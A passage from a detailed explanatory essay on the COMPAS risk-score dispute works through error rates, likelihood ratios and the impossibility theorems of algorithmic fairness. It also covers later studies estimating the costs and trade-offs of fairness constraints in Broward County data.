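Flores and colleagues used logistic regressions to predict a new arrest within two years among the 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's regression sample. In a model with only age, sex and race, the odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adding the decile score lowered the ratio to 1.09, too close to 1 to count as a difference. Each extra decile multiplied the odds by about 1.3, nearly the same for both races. The score's AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants.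 They concluded that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

This is better evidence for Northpointe's position than the company's own table, because it uses all ten scores and does not depend on a cutoff. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found much the same when they compared white and Black defendants with the same score. Among those who scored 7, for example, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended.

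The result for violent offences is less clear than the rejoinder implies. After adjusting for the score, age and sex, Black defendants had 1.24 times white defendants' odds of a new violent arrest, a difference the rejoinder treats as insignificant. But in its table, adding race improved the model's chi-square, a measure of fit, by 5.15, more than the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 0.05 level. The difference would not be significant at the stricter 0.001 level that the rejoinder recommends for large samples. Here too, the difference is in the opposite direction from what would be expected if the scores exaggerated Black defendants' risk.

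Some of their other criticisms are weak. They write that ProPublica applied COMPAS to the wrong population, because Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not people awaiting trial. They say this alone is enough to discredit the study. If so, it would also discredit their reanalysis, which uses the same defendants. The objection applies instead to Broward County, where officials used the scores before trial.

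They also recalculated the error rates, counting only high scores as higher risk, and argued that this produces "a somewhat different pattern". The false positive rates fall to 5 percent for white defendants and 14 percent for Black defendants, but the rate for Black defendants is still nearly three times as high. At that cutoff, COMPAS missed 80 percent of the white defendants who reoffended and 62 percent of the Black defendants who did.

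In their harshly worded paper, Flores and colleagues accused the reporters of "data torturing" for relying on the result that narrowly missed statistical significance, and suggested that they should have asked a criminologist. Julia Angwin responded by annotating the paper, and H2O's online casebook *Ethics and Governance of AI* (2019) includes her annotations.

### The view from the defendant's side

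Northpointe did not deny that the error rates differed, but described the pattern as a natural consequence of applying unbiased rules to groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica answered, "That is true, but not the whole story." The reporters argued that a test might be equally useful to judges for both races and still be unfair to defendants, especially those it wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend. They quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

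Brookings' *Are criminal risk assessment scores racist?*, an early outside commentary, sided with Northpointe. It argued that a group with a higher rate of reoffending will always have a higher false positive rate, even if the score is unbiased, so one can learn nothing about the algorithm from the disparity. This is overstated, because a perfect score would have no false positives for anyone, and an agency could equalise the rates by setting a different cutoff for each group. But with an imperfect score and a single cutoff, one would expect a gap in this direction when reoffending rates differ as they do in Broward County.

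ProPublica also compared the share of defendants labelled higher risk with the share who reoffended. COMPAS labelled 59 percent of Black defendants higher risk, though only 51 percent reoffended. It labelled 35 percent of white defendants higher risk, and 39 percent reoffended. The reporters took this to mean that the software put too many Black defendants in the higher-risk group and underestimated the risk of white defendants.

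But the comparison depends on the cutoff, and a score of 5 was never a forecast that the person would reoffend. If only scores of 8 or more count as higher risk, the group includes 27 percent of Black defendants and 11 percent of white defendants, according to the tables in the criminologists' rejoinder. Both figures are far below the shares who reoffended, so by the same reasoning COMPAS would have underestimated the risk for both groups. A narrower version of ProPublica's point does hold. At the cutoff of 5, there were more false positives than false negatives among Black defendants (805 to 532) but fewer among white defendants (349 to 461).

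### What the likelihood ratios show

The technical reply contains a more serious mistake. Northpointe had accused the reporters of neglecting base rates, and they responded with likelihood ratios, which do not depend on the base rate. The positive likelihood ratio is the share of reoffenders who got the higher-risk label divided by the share of non-reoffenders who got it. It was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded from these ratios that, among people with a higher-risk score, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants.

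That does not follow. A likelihood ratio measures how much the label changes the odds of reoffending. To find out how likely someone with the label is to reoffend, one must multiply the ratio by the odds before the label was known, which are the number in the group who reoffended divided by the number who did not:

odds with the label = prior odds × likelihood ratio

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
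| Prior odds | 966 / 1,488 = 0.649 | 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.059 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.23 | 1.61 |
| Odds with the label | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| Chance of reoffending | 1.45 / 2.45 = 59% | 1.70 / 2.70 = 63% |

A Black defendant labelled higher-risk is slightly more likely to reoffend than a white defendant with the same label, as ProPublica reported in its original analysis. The label raises a white defendant's odds of reoffending by more, but his odds start much lower. The reporters left out the starting odds, which was the error they denied making.

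The ratios do show that a higher-risk label was more informative about white defendants, but a low-risk label was more informative about Black defendants. ProPublica's tables give negative likelihood ratios of 0.62 for white and 0.51 for Black defendants, so a low score cut a Black defendant's odds of reoffending by about half and a white defendant's by a little over a third. The technical reply mentions only the ratio for higher-risk labels.

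### What the two sides agreed on

In August 2016 the data scientist Abe Gong asked ProPublica's Jeff Larson, on the code-sharing site GitHub, what the reporters meant by "bias" (abegong, 2016). He wanted to know whether they were claiming that the scores were statistically biased, meaning that they predicted more reoffending among Black defendants than actually occurred, or that the scores were unfair even without such a bias. Larson told him to look more closely at the published articles. Gong replied that he had read them more than once, that they never defined the word, and that the two sides were "talking past each other".

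Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed much less about the numbers. Both used the same Broward County records and counted a new arrest or charge as reoffending, although Brookings warned that this can mislead if the score changes what happens to the defendant. If a high score sends someone to drug counselling and the counselling works, the data will count the score as a false positive.

Both sides accepted that the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among Black defendants. ProPublica agreed that about 60 percent of people labelled higher risk reoffended, regardless of race. Northpointe's own tables, as Larson pointed out, show a higher false positive rate for Black defendants at every cutoff from 5 upward.

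## The proofs that the two kinds of fairness conflict

The facts that both sides accepted were linked. If Black defendants have a higher recorded rate of reoffending than white defendants, and a higher-risk label means the same likelihood of reoffending for both races, then the error rates must differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this for labels such as "higher risk". At about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability.

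The conflict is older than COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

### From the table to the identity

Chouldechova's result can be derived just by counting the people in each cell of a two-by-two table. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of these people whom the tool labels lower-risk, so the tool correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) people higher-risk.

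With PPV standing for the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect higher-risk labels for each correct one. If the PPV is 60 percent, for example, there are 40 wrong labels for every 60 right ones, or two thirds of a wrong label for each right one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct labels gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

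FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula makes no assumption about how the tool works. It holds for any such table with at least one correct higher-risk label, including a table of a judge's guesses. With ProPublica's counts it gives:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.059 | 966 / 1,488 = 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 805 / 1,369 = 0.588 | 349 / 505 = 0.691 |
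| 1 − FNR | 1,369 / 1,901 = 0.720 | 505 / 966 = 0.523 |
| Product: FPR | 0.448 | 0.235 |

These are ProPublica's 45 and 23 percent.

Now suppose that COMPAS had a PPV of 62 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent for both groups, which are roughly the rates for all the defendants together. Only the first factor would then differ between the groups, and the false positive rates would be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. Other shared values would change both rates but not their ratio, which is always 1.059/0.649, or 1.63.

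The actual ratio of Black to white false positive rates was 1.91. COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which raised the ratio. Its higher-risk label was right slightly more often for Black defendants, which lowered the ratio a little. Some gap was therefore unavoidable given predictive parity, but not necessarily one as large as ProPublica found.

Under the formula, the gap between the groups can appear in different measures. With equal predictive values, an agency could have equal false positive rates if the tool labelled white reoffenders as higher risk 1.63 times as often as Black reoffenders. It could instead equalise both error rates, but the label would then mean different things for the two groups. If both groups had a false positive rate of 30 percent and a false negative rate of 42 percent, 67 percent of the Black defendants labelled higher risk would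 reoffend, compared with 56 percent of the white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to consider race when reading the label. Equalising the error rates may also reduce public safety.

### A short proof for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues studied scores such as 0.3 or 0.7 that are meant as probabilities. A COMPAS decile is only a rank, but anyone with outcome data can convert it by replacing each decile with the share of people at that decile who reoffended. Kleinberg and colleagues set three conditions:

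- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30 percent of the people who score 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are the counterparts of equal false positive and false negative rates for a score without a cutoff.

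To see why the conditions conflict, take 50 people in one group who all score 0.3. Their scores add up to 15, and calibration means that 15 of them reoffend. The same is true at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of reoffenders, and its average score equals its base rate p. Call the average score of the non-reoffenders x and that of the reoffenders y. Then:

(1 − p)x + py = p

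Under the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Writing the equation once with base rate p₁ and once with p₂, and subtracting, gives:

(p₁ − p₂)(y − x) = p₁ − p₂

Either the two groups have equal base rates, or y − x, the average score of reoffenders minus that of non-reoffenders, is 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, a difference of 1 requires every reoffender to score 1 and every non-reoffender to score 0, which is perfect prediction.

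The Broward figures show why the conditions conflict. The base rates differ by 12 percentage points, so calibrated scores must average 0.12 higher for Black defendants. Under balance, their average can be higher only because more of them reoffend. If reoffenders scored 0.1 higher than non-reoffenders on average, the difference in base rates would raise Black defendants' average by only 0.012. The remaining 0.108 would have to come from giving Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with the same outcome, which balance rules out. The better the tool separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders, the smaller this remainder is.

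The proof uses only the average scores, so a much weaker condition than calibration leads to the same conflict. If each group's average score missed its base rate by the same amount, the error would cancel in the subtraction. Smola and Smola credit this extension to a 2024 paper by Stewart and colleagues.

Kleinberg and colleagues noted that their theorem also covers tools that use race as an input and scores assigned by people. They also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They did not recommend which condition to give up.

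### How the two theorems differ

Chouldechova's theorem concerns a single cutoff and the people on either side of it, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues compare average scores over the whole range. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given cutoff, as the invented example with scores of 6 and 9 showed. When it does, Chouldechova's theorem does not require unequal error rates at that cutoff, but Kleinberg and colleagues' result still requires the average scores to differ.

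The proofs also allow different exceptions. Suppose everyone a tool labels higher risk goes on to reoffend, but the tool misses half the reoffenders in each group. For both groups, its predictive value is 100 percent, its false positive rate is zero, and its false negative rate is 50 percent. The tool has predictive parity and error-rate balance without being a perfect predictor. It does not meet the conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues, because calibration also applies to low scores, and a larger share of the people labeled low risk would reoffend in the group with the higher base rate. The exception does not apply to COMPAS, because about four in ten of its higher-risk labels were wrong.

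Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, studied the ratio of people labelled higher risk to people who reoffended, which ProPublica had also compared in its reply to Northpointe. Miconi proved that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool with equal ratios can have neither error-rate balance nor equal reoffending rates under both labels.

But the ratio is (1 − FNR)/PPV, so it is equal across groups whenever those two rates are. In the earlier example, where everyone has a PPV of 62 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent, ProPublica's complaint about the number of labels would disappear, but its complaint about false positives would remain. Miconi warned against using results like his as "a cover for obvious injustices". If base rates differ, every imperfect tool will look biased on some measure, but that does not mean arithmetic explains every observed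 disparity.

### Calibration with one equal error rate

Since all the conditions cannot hold together, an agency might try to keep calibration and equalise only the errors it considers worst. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out what this would involve. They treat the average score of the non-reoffenders, x, as a generalised false positive rate, and 1 − y as a generalised false negative rate. The equation above then becomes:

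x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

On a graph of the two error rates, every calibrated set of scores for a given group is a point on the same straight line through the origin. Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, which meet only at the origin, where nobody gets a wrong score. This is a geometric form of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Equalising only one rate is less demanding, because the groups' points need to share only one coordinate.

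If the tool already predicts as well as the data allow for both groups, an agency can match their error rates only by making the scores less accurate for the group with the lower error rate. Pleiss and colleagues do this by picking some members of that group at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because people picked at random reoffend at the base rate. They prove that no other method can keep calibration and equalise the chosen error rate with fewer errors.

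Even equalising the generalised false positive rate, which is the average score of defendants who did not reoffend, proved impossible on COMPAS data while keeping the scores calibrated. The least informative calibrated score gives every white defendant the white base rate, which is 0.39 in ProPublica's table, so the average for white non-reoffenders cannot be higher than that. The average for Black non-reoffenders was already higher, so even discarding every individual prediction about white defendants would not have closed the gap.

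Where the method does work, it makes predictions less accurate for one group, widens the gap in the other error rate and ignores some defendants' information at random. A court is unlikely to accept that a defendant's record was ignored because of a coin toss. Pleiss and colleagues shared this concern and suggested improving the predictions for Black defendants with more data or better inputs. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) develops a similar idea, allowing the amount of information collected to differ between groups. It reports substantially lower error rates for both groups than randomly withholding predictions, using the same total amount of information.

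### Calibrated scores and equal-error labels

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a way to have calibrated scores and equal error rates on the same COMPAS data. They require the scores to be calibrated, but they require equal error rates only for the labels people get based on whether their score is above or below a cutoff. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns average scores, so it does not rule out this combination.

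The earlier example of equal error rates shows how it works. With a false positive rate of 30 percent and a false negative rate of 42 percent in both groups, the reoffending rates under each label would be:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk | 67% | 56% |
| Labelled low risk | 39% | 28% |

If each person's score is the percentage in their cell, the scores are calibrated by construction. For example, 67 percent of the people who score 0.67 reoffend. Both higher-risk scores are above 0.54, the cutoff Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar used for COMPAS, and both low-risk scores are below it. Applying that single cutoff to everyone therefore produces labels with equal error rates. The average scores must still differ, and non-reoffenders average 0.47 if they are Black and 0.36 if they are white.

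In this simplified version, no Black defendant has the same score as a white defendant, so calibration guarantees very little. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar keep more of the original detail. Their method finds the error rates, equal for both races, that produce the fewest wrong labels, then changes the COMPAS scores as little as possible to reach them. On the Broward data, it removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

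With this method, a higher-risk label has to mean a greater chance of reoffending for Black defendants than for white defendants, so the method lacks the predictive parity that Northpointe defended. Unlike COMPAS, it also uses race, and it changes some people's scores at random, so two defendants with identical COMPAS scores can get different labels. The labels are less accurate overall than the best available ones. The equality also depends on judges using the intended cutoff. In the example above, a judge who used a cutoff of 0.6 instead would label no white defendants higher risk. Scores can be designed to preserve the equality across a range of cutoffs, but they are less accurate.

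This result shows that predictive parity at the cutoff made COMPAS's unequal error rates inevitable. The theorems are commonly misread as showing that calibration alone did so. The result is less attractive as a proposal for courts, because it gives people who read the label a reason to treat it differently for each race.

### How much room small gaps leave

In practice, the rates don't need to match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined what happens if an agency tolerates small gaps between groups in the false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value. On a grid of possible values, they counted the combinations of rates that satisfy Chouldechova's formula. They found 3,640 when the gaps had to be zero and 199,314 when each could be up to 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as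 the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

Broward's base rates differ by 12 points, so there should be room, and the formula confirms it. These rates fit the county's base rates, and no gap exceeds 5 points:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 27% | 22% |
| False negative rate | 55% | 51% |
| Predictive value | 64% | 59% |

The white column is close to what COMPAS achieved, but the Black column is worse than COMPAS could do. COMPAS's results at cutoffs of 5 and 8 suggest that, at a false positive rate of 27 percent, it could catch over half of the Black reoffenders instead of the 45 percent in the table. Catching more of them, however, would raise the predictive value for Black defendants to about 68 percent and push the gap in predictive value back above 5 points. Near ProPublica's cutoff, an agency could bring all three gaps within 5 points only by deliberately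 making the tool less accurate about Black defendants, much as Pleiss and colleagues found for exact equality.

Bell and colleagues also used a solver to search five real datasets, which did not include COMPAS, for a set of people whose selection would keep all three gaps small. It often found one. For commuting times in New York, where the base rates of racial groups differed by up to 21 points, it found suitable sets containing from 5 to 55 percent of the people. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates of urban and rural pupils differed by 18 points, it found none.

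But the solver was given everyone's outcome beforehand, so its success proves that a fair selection exists, not that a tool could find one before the outcomes are known. The paper also reports that fair selections are easier to find when fewer people are selected. This may be partly because a tool that labels hardly anyone has a false positive rate near zero and a false negative rate near 100 percent for every group, which makes the gaps between groups small without making the tool useful. A tolerance in percentage points also allows large relative differences when rates are low. For example, false positive rates of 5 and 10 percent differ by only 5 points, but one is double the other.

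### A fixed total of unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether the conditions hold with an equation for how far they fail. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated for each group:

gaps in scores between people with the same outcome + gaps in outcomes between people with the same score = mean squared error × difference in group share

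The left side adds up the two kinds of unfairness, giving more weight to outcomes and scores that are common and that include many people from both groups. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for reoffending and 0 for not. The difference in group share is the Black share of reoffenders minus the Black share of non-reoffenders. If both kinds of unfairness are zero, the right side must be zero, which means perfect prediction or equal base rates. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is therefore a special case of this equation.

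The two-label version of their equation can be calculated from ProPublica's table. Black defendants make up 66.3 percent of the reoffenders and 54.7 percent of the non-reoffenders, a difference of 0.116. If each label is treated as predicting the overall reoffending rate of the people who have it, the mean squared error is 0.226. Multiplying the two gives a total of about 0.026. Racial gaps in error rates account for 56 percent of this total, and racial gaps in reoffending among people with the same label account for the other 44 percent. Two thirds of that 44 percent comes from the low-risk label. The labels therefore failed to meet either standard of fairness, but the shares depend on the equation's weights and do not measure how much each gap matters morally.

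Elzayn and Goldin conclude that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the gaps always add up to a smaller total when the score is more accurate. They trained models on COMPAS data and found that the total fell as they added informative inputs. When they instead applied standard methods for reducing one kind of gap, another kind tended to grow, and the total rose because accuracy fell. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so a low total does not guarantee that every gap is small.

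### Wider and narrower versions

*The Pokémon Theorem* extends the impossibility from particular pairs of conditions to every finite checklist of fairness tests. Smola and Smola prove that if the data for two groups differ in any way, a tool can pass every test on the list and still fail another, even when the base rates are equal. Their framework counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including a difference in something like age, so the result is less damaging than it sounds. On COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the two best-chosen tests was already too small to measure.

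Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. In their example, the outcome can be any number from 0 to 1, and the tool can detect only whether it is above one half. The tool predicts 0.75 if it is and 0.25 if it isn't. One group has far more people in the upper half, but within each half the two groups' outcomes are distributed alike. The predictions are then calibrated for both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same score, even though the tool is imperfect and the groups differ on average. Real data would rarely fit this pattern, and Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under which the conflict returns. The example doesn't apply to COMPAS studies, which use a yes-or-no outcome.

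The theorems also take the base rates as given, although people may behave differently once they know how a court will judge them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a 2020 model by Jung and colleagues in which people decide whether to commit a crime partly in response to the rule for classifying them. In this model, the rule that minimises crime also gives both groups equal error rates if the evidence available about individuals is equally informative for both. Predictive values can still differ, so the model is consistent with Chouldechova's formula, which holds for any base rates. But the base rates themselves may depend partly on how the court uses the score.

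## The estimate of what equal error rates would cost

An agency with an imperfect score has to give up one kind of fairness or another, but the proofs don't establish how large the loss is with each choice. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated it for Broward County in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). The five researchers, four of whom had written the Washington Post reanalysis, considered a county that detains 30 percent of defendants before trial. They estimated that if the county required equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants, the people it released would commit 7 percent more violent crime than under a rule designed only for public safety.

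### Why a judge would use one threshold

The argument starts with a judge who must release or detain each defendant and who cares about two things: the violent crime that detention prevents and the harm that detention does. Let c be the cost of detaining one person, as a fraction of the benefit of preventing one violent crime. Let p be the chance that a defendant would commit such a crime if free. The expected gain from detaining that defendant is then:

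gain = p − c

The judge should detain everyone whose risk is above c and release everyone else. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the threshold is 50 percent. The formula does not include race. If a judge raised the threshold for one group, some people would be released even though detaining them would do more good than harm. Lowering it would jail people for whom the harm of detention is greater than the good. A county with a fixed number of jail places also applies a single threshold if it fills them with the riskiest defendants.

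A single threshold usually produces different false positive rates across groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a county that wants equal rates does best by setting a different threshold for each group.

The proof works by swapping detained people for riskier people who were released. Suppose a rule detains ten members of a group who each have a 10 percent risk of committing a violent crime, while it releases other members with a 40 percent risk. The county could instead release those ten and detain 15 of the riskier people. About nine people in either set would not have offended, so the false positive rate stays the same. But about six of the 15 would have committed a violent crime, compared with one of the ten. The county detains five more people and prevents five more crimes, which is a gain whenever detaining someone does less harm than a crime. When no such swap is left,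 the rule detains everyone in the group above some level of risk and releases everyone below it.

### Unequal errors from correct scores

An example with two invented groups of 200 people shows why a single threshold can give unequal error rates even when every score is right. Everyone has either a 20 percent or a 60 percent risk of reoffending, and the county detains anyone whose risk is above 50 percent.

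| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% risk | 100 | 160 |
| People with a 60% risk, all detained | 100 | 40 |
| People who would not reoffend | 120 | 144 |
| Detained people who would not reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The false positive rate is three times as high in group A as in group B, although the county treats any two people with the same risk alike. This is because group A has more people above the threshold, and four in ten of them would not have reoffended. The false negative rate is lower in group A, at 25 percent compared with 57 percent in group B.

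Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. A biased decision-maker sets a lower threshold, or margin, for one group than for another, and detains its members at a lower risk. Error rates average over everyone above or below the threshold, including people far from it, so they can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same. Economists developed the idea to study human decisions, such as a police officer's choice of whom to search, where nobody can observe the threshold directly. An algorithm's threshold can be observed, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues think it odd to judge fairness by error rates instead.

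Suppose the county now equalises the false positive rates but still detains 140 people. It can release 25 of the people in group A who have a 60 percent chance of reoffending and detain 25 of the people in group B who have a 20 percent chance. Both false positive rates become 25 percent. The number of reoffenders in jail falls from 84 to 74, and the number who are free rises from 52 to 62.

The base rates in this example are 40 and 28 percent, but the same conflict can arise when base rates are equal. If a group C had 200 people, each with a 40 percent risk, its base rate would equal group A's, but the county would detain none of its members, so its false positive rate would be zero. The conflict requires only that risk be spread differently within the groups, unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which requires unequal base rates.

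Because of inframarginality, the gap in error rates that ProPublica found cannot by itself prove that COMPAS is biased. But the example assumes that the scores are right, and inframarginality doesn't prove that they are.

### The Broward estimates

For their estimates, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and counted only arrests for violent crime within two years. They measured risk with their own model instead of the COMPAS scores, training it on the other information in the file except race. The model ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS's violence score did (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73), and adding race did not improve it.

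They fixed the share of people detained at 30 percent because about that share had a violence score of 5 or more. They then found the safest rule under each of three fairness requirements, choosing the thresholds on 70 percent of the data and testing them on the rest. They repeated this with 100 random splits and reported the averages.

| Requirement | Detainees who are "low risk" | Added violent crime |
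|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means only outside the riskiest 30 percent, so some of these people may fall just below that cutoff. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the county would detain 300. Under equal false positive rates, 42 of the 300 would be people whom a single threshold would have released, and 42 riskier people would go free in their place. To equalize the rates, the county would have to lower the threshold for white defendants and raise it for Black defendants, so the extra detainees would be white and the extra people released would be Black.

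Pursuing safety alone would lead to racial disparities in detention. With a single threshold, the county would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. Among people who would not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white ones.

The 7 percent figure depends on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that detention prevents every violent crime the defendant would have committed in the next two years. Most defendants wait much less than two years for trial and can offend once released, so the real increase over two years would probably be smaller. The estimate also treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, although jailing a child's only carer does more harm than jailing someone without children. It leaves out long-term effects and has no margin of error.

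The estimate also holds only if the county detains a fixed 30 percent of defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that raising the threshold for everyone would reduce wrongful detention in both groups. Better data would also reduce it, and supervising risky defendants in the community would make each mistake less harmful. In the Washington Post, Corbett-Davies and colleagues had gone further, writing that the racial gap in errors creates an obligation to look for alternatives, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring.

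A county could also settle for nearly equal error rates. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose keeping the difference in false negative rates within a small tolerance, which can allow more accurate predictions than exact equality. This would still require two thresholds. In Broward, a single threshold produced a gap of 18 percentage points in false positive rates, far more than a small tolerance would allow.

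With a separate threshold for each race, a county would sometimes release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant with the same risk. American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to such a rule.

### Calibrated scores that discriminate

Suppose the members of group C are really like those of group A, half with a 20 percent risk and half with a 60 percent risk, but someone deliberately discards the information that tells them apart and gives everyone the average score, 40. The score is still calibrated, since 40 percent of the people who receive it reoffend. But a hundred people with a 60 percent risk now go free, while the county jails everyone with that risk in group A.

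Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that calibrated scores can still be used to discriminate. In their example, a decision-maker wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone with a risk score above 30 percent. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20 percent. Black and white defendants scored at 20 percent reoffend equally often, so the scores are calibrated, yet everyone he detains is Black. American banks did something similar in redlining, when they ignored information about individual applicants and judged them by their neighbourhood in order to refuse creditworthy minority customers. The decision-maker differs from the banks in that he ignores information about the people he wants to favour.

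Corbett-Davies and colleagues had no evidence that any maker of risk scores had done this deliberately, but carelessness can have the same effect. Their model slightly outperformed COMPAS, which suggests that the violence score omits some useful information, though the difference may also reflect Northpointe's not having fitted COMPAS to Broward County. Scores and outcomes alone are not enough to rule out such omissions. As long as Northpointe keeps the calculation secret, this weakens its best evidence, which is that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at similar rates.

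*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) turned these arguments into a general critique, rejecting three common definitions of fairness: ignoring traits such as race and sex, equalising error rates, and calibration. Its case against ignoring such traits draws on COMPAS scores from Broward County, where fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who applied one cutoff to these scores would jail some women while releasing riskier men.

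They recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible, using sex or race where it helps, and then treating people with similar risks alike. On this view, the impossibility theorems are less troubling because they show a conflict between flawed definitions of fairness rather than a limit on fairness. In a rewritten version under the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that policies built to satisfy the usual definitions are typically "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning another available policy would serve all the goals better.

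The case for a single threshold is strongest if the harms and benefits of detention are about the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so the benefit of detaining a dangerous person goes mostly to that person's own community. If so, releasing riskier Black defendants to equalise error rates would mostly endanger Black residents. But they also cite a later argument by Huq that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one. Their formula would then require different thresholds, because it supports a single one only if the harms are assumed to be equal. For example, if the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining a white defendant but only 1.6 times the harm of detaining a Black defendant, the threshold is 50 percent for white defendants and 62.5 percent for Black defendants.

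### The objection that arrests are the wrong yardstick

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) reject the idea that fairness rules lead to more crime. They argue that a court wants to know who will commit a crime, but the data record who gets arrested, and police arrest Black people more readily. A fairness rule that makes a tool worse at predicting arrests may therefore make it no worse, or even better, at predicting crime.

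They support this with two sets of results, the first from ProPublica's file of COMPAS scores. They used three causal inference methods that compare Black defendants with other defendants whose recorded characteristics are similar, either by giving some people more weight or by matching similar people. They report that Black defendants' scores were 12 to 19 percent higher than those of otherwise similar people, and that race causes the difference.

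The file cannot support that conclusion. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, but none of these is in their list of variables, which covers age, sex, marital status, language, legal and custody status, and some administrative details. So someone with ten prior arrests and someone with none can count as "otherwise similar". The comparison controls for less than ProPublica's regression, which included the number of prior offences.

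Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also wrongly call the file COMPAS's training data. It contains scores that Broward County produced in 2013 and 2014, years after Northpointe began selling COMPAS. The file includes only one of the five inputs in the company's printed formula for violent risk, which is age, and none of the four main inputs to the general score. It also doesn't record who reoffended, as the article acknowledges, so nobody could train a recidivism tool on it. Its 60,789 rows are not separate people, because each assessment has three rows, one each for the risks of recidivism, violence and missing court.

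Cofone and Khern-am-nuai claim that tools like COMPAS amplify the bias in their data. They trained a standard model on the file, in which Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label. In the model's predictions, they were 2.66 times as likely. But the labels in the file are COMPAS's output, so the experiment shows that an imitation of COMPAS had a larger racial gap than COMPAS. It does not show that COMPAS had a larger gap than the arrest data behind it.

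A model that gives each person the likelier label can also be expected to exaggerate differences between groups somewhat. If 60 percent of one kind of defendant and 40 percent of another have a high-risk label, and the model has no other information, it will label all of the first kind high risk and none of the second. This is a danger of turning probabilities into yes-or-no labels, but it would arise with unbiased data too.

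### A fair model that labels almost nobody

The second set of results concerns accuracy. Here Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used ProPublica's two-year data, which do record new arrests, after correcting the error that Barenstein had found. They generated a series of models, from one that was as accurate as possible to one that labelled nearly equal shares of Black and other defendants high risk. Their tables give these results for 1,244 people, 441 of whom had a new arrest:

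| | Most accurate model | Equal-share model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 300 | 23 |
| Rearrested but labelled low risk | 231 | 421 |
| Not rearrested but labelled high risk | 90 | 3 |
| Correct labels | 923 | 820 |

The article defines a "positive" as a high-risk label, but the counts in these tables make sense only if a positive is a low-risk label.

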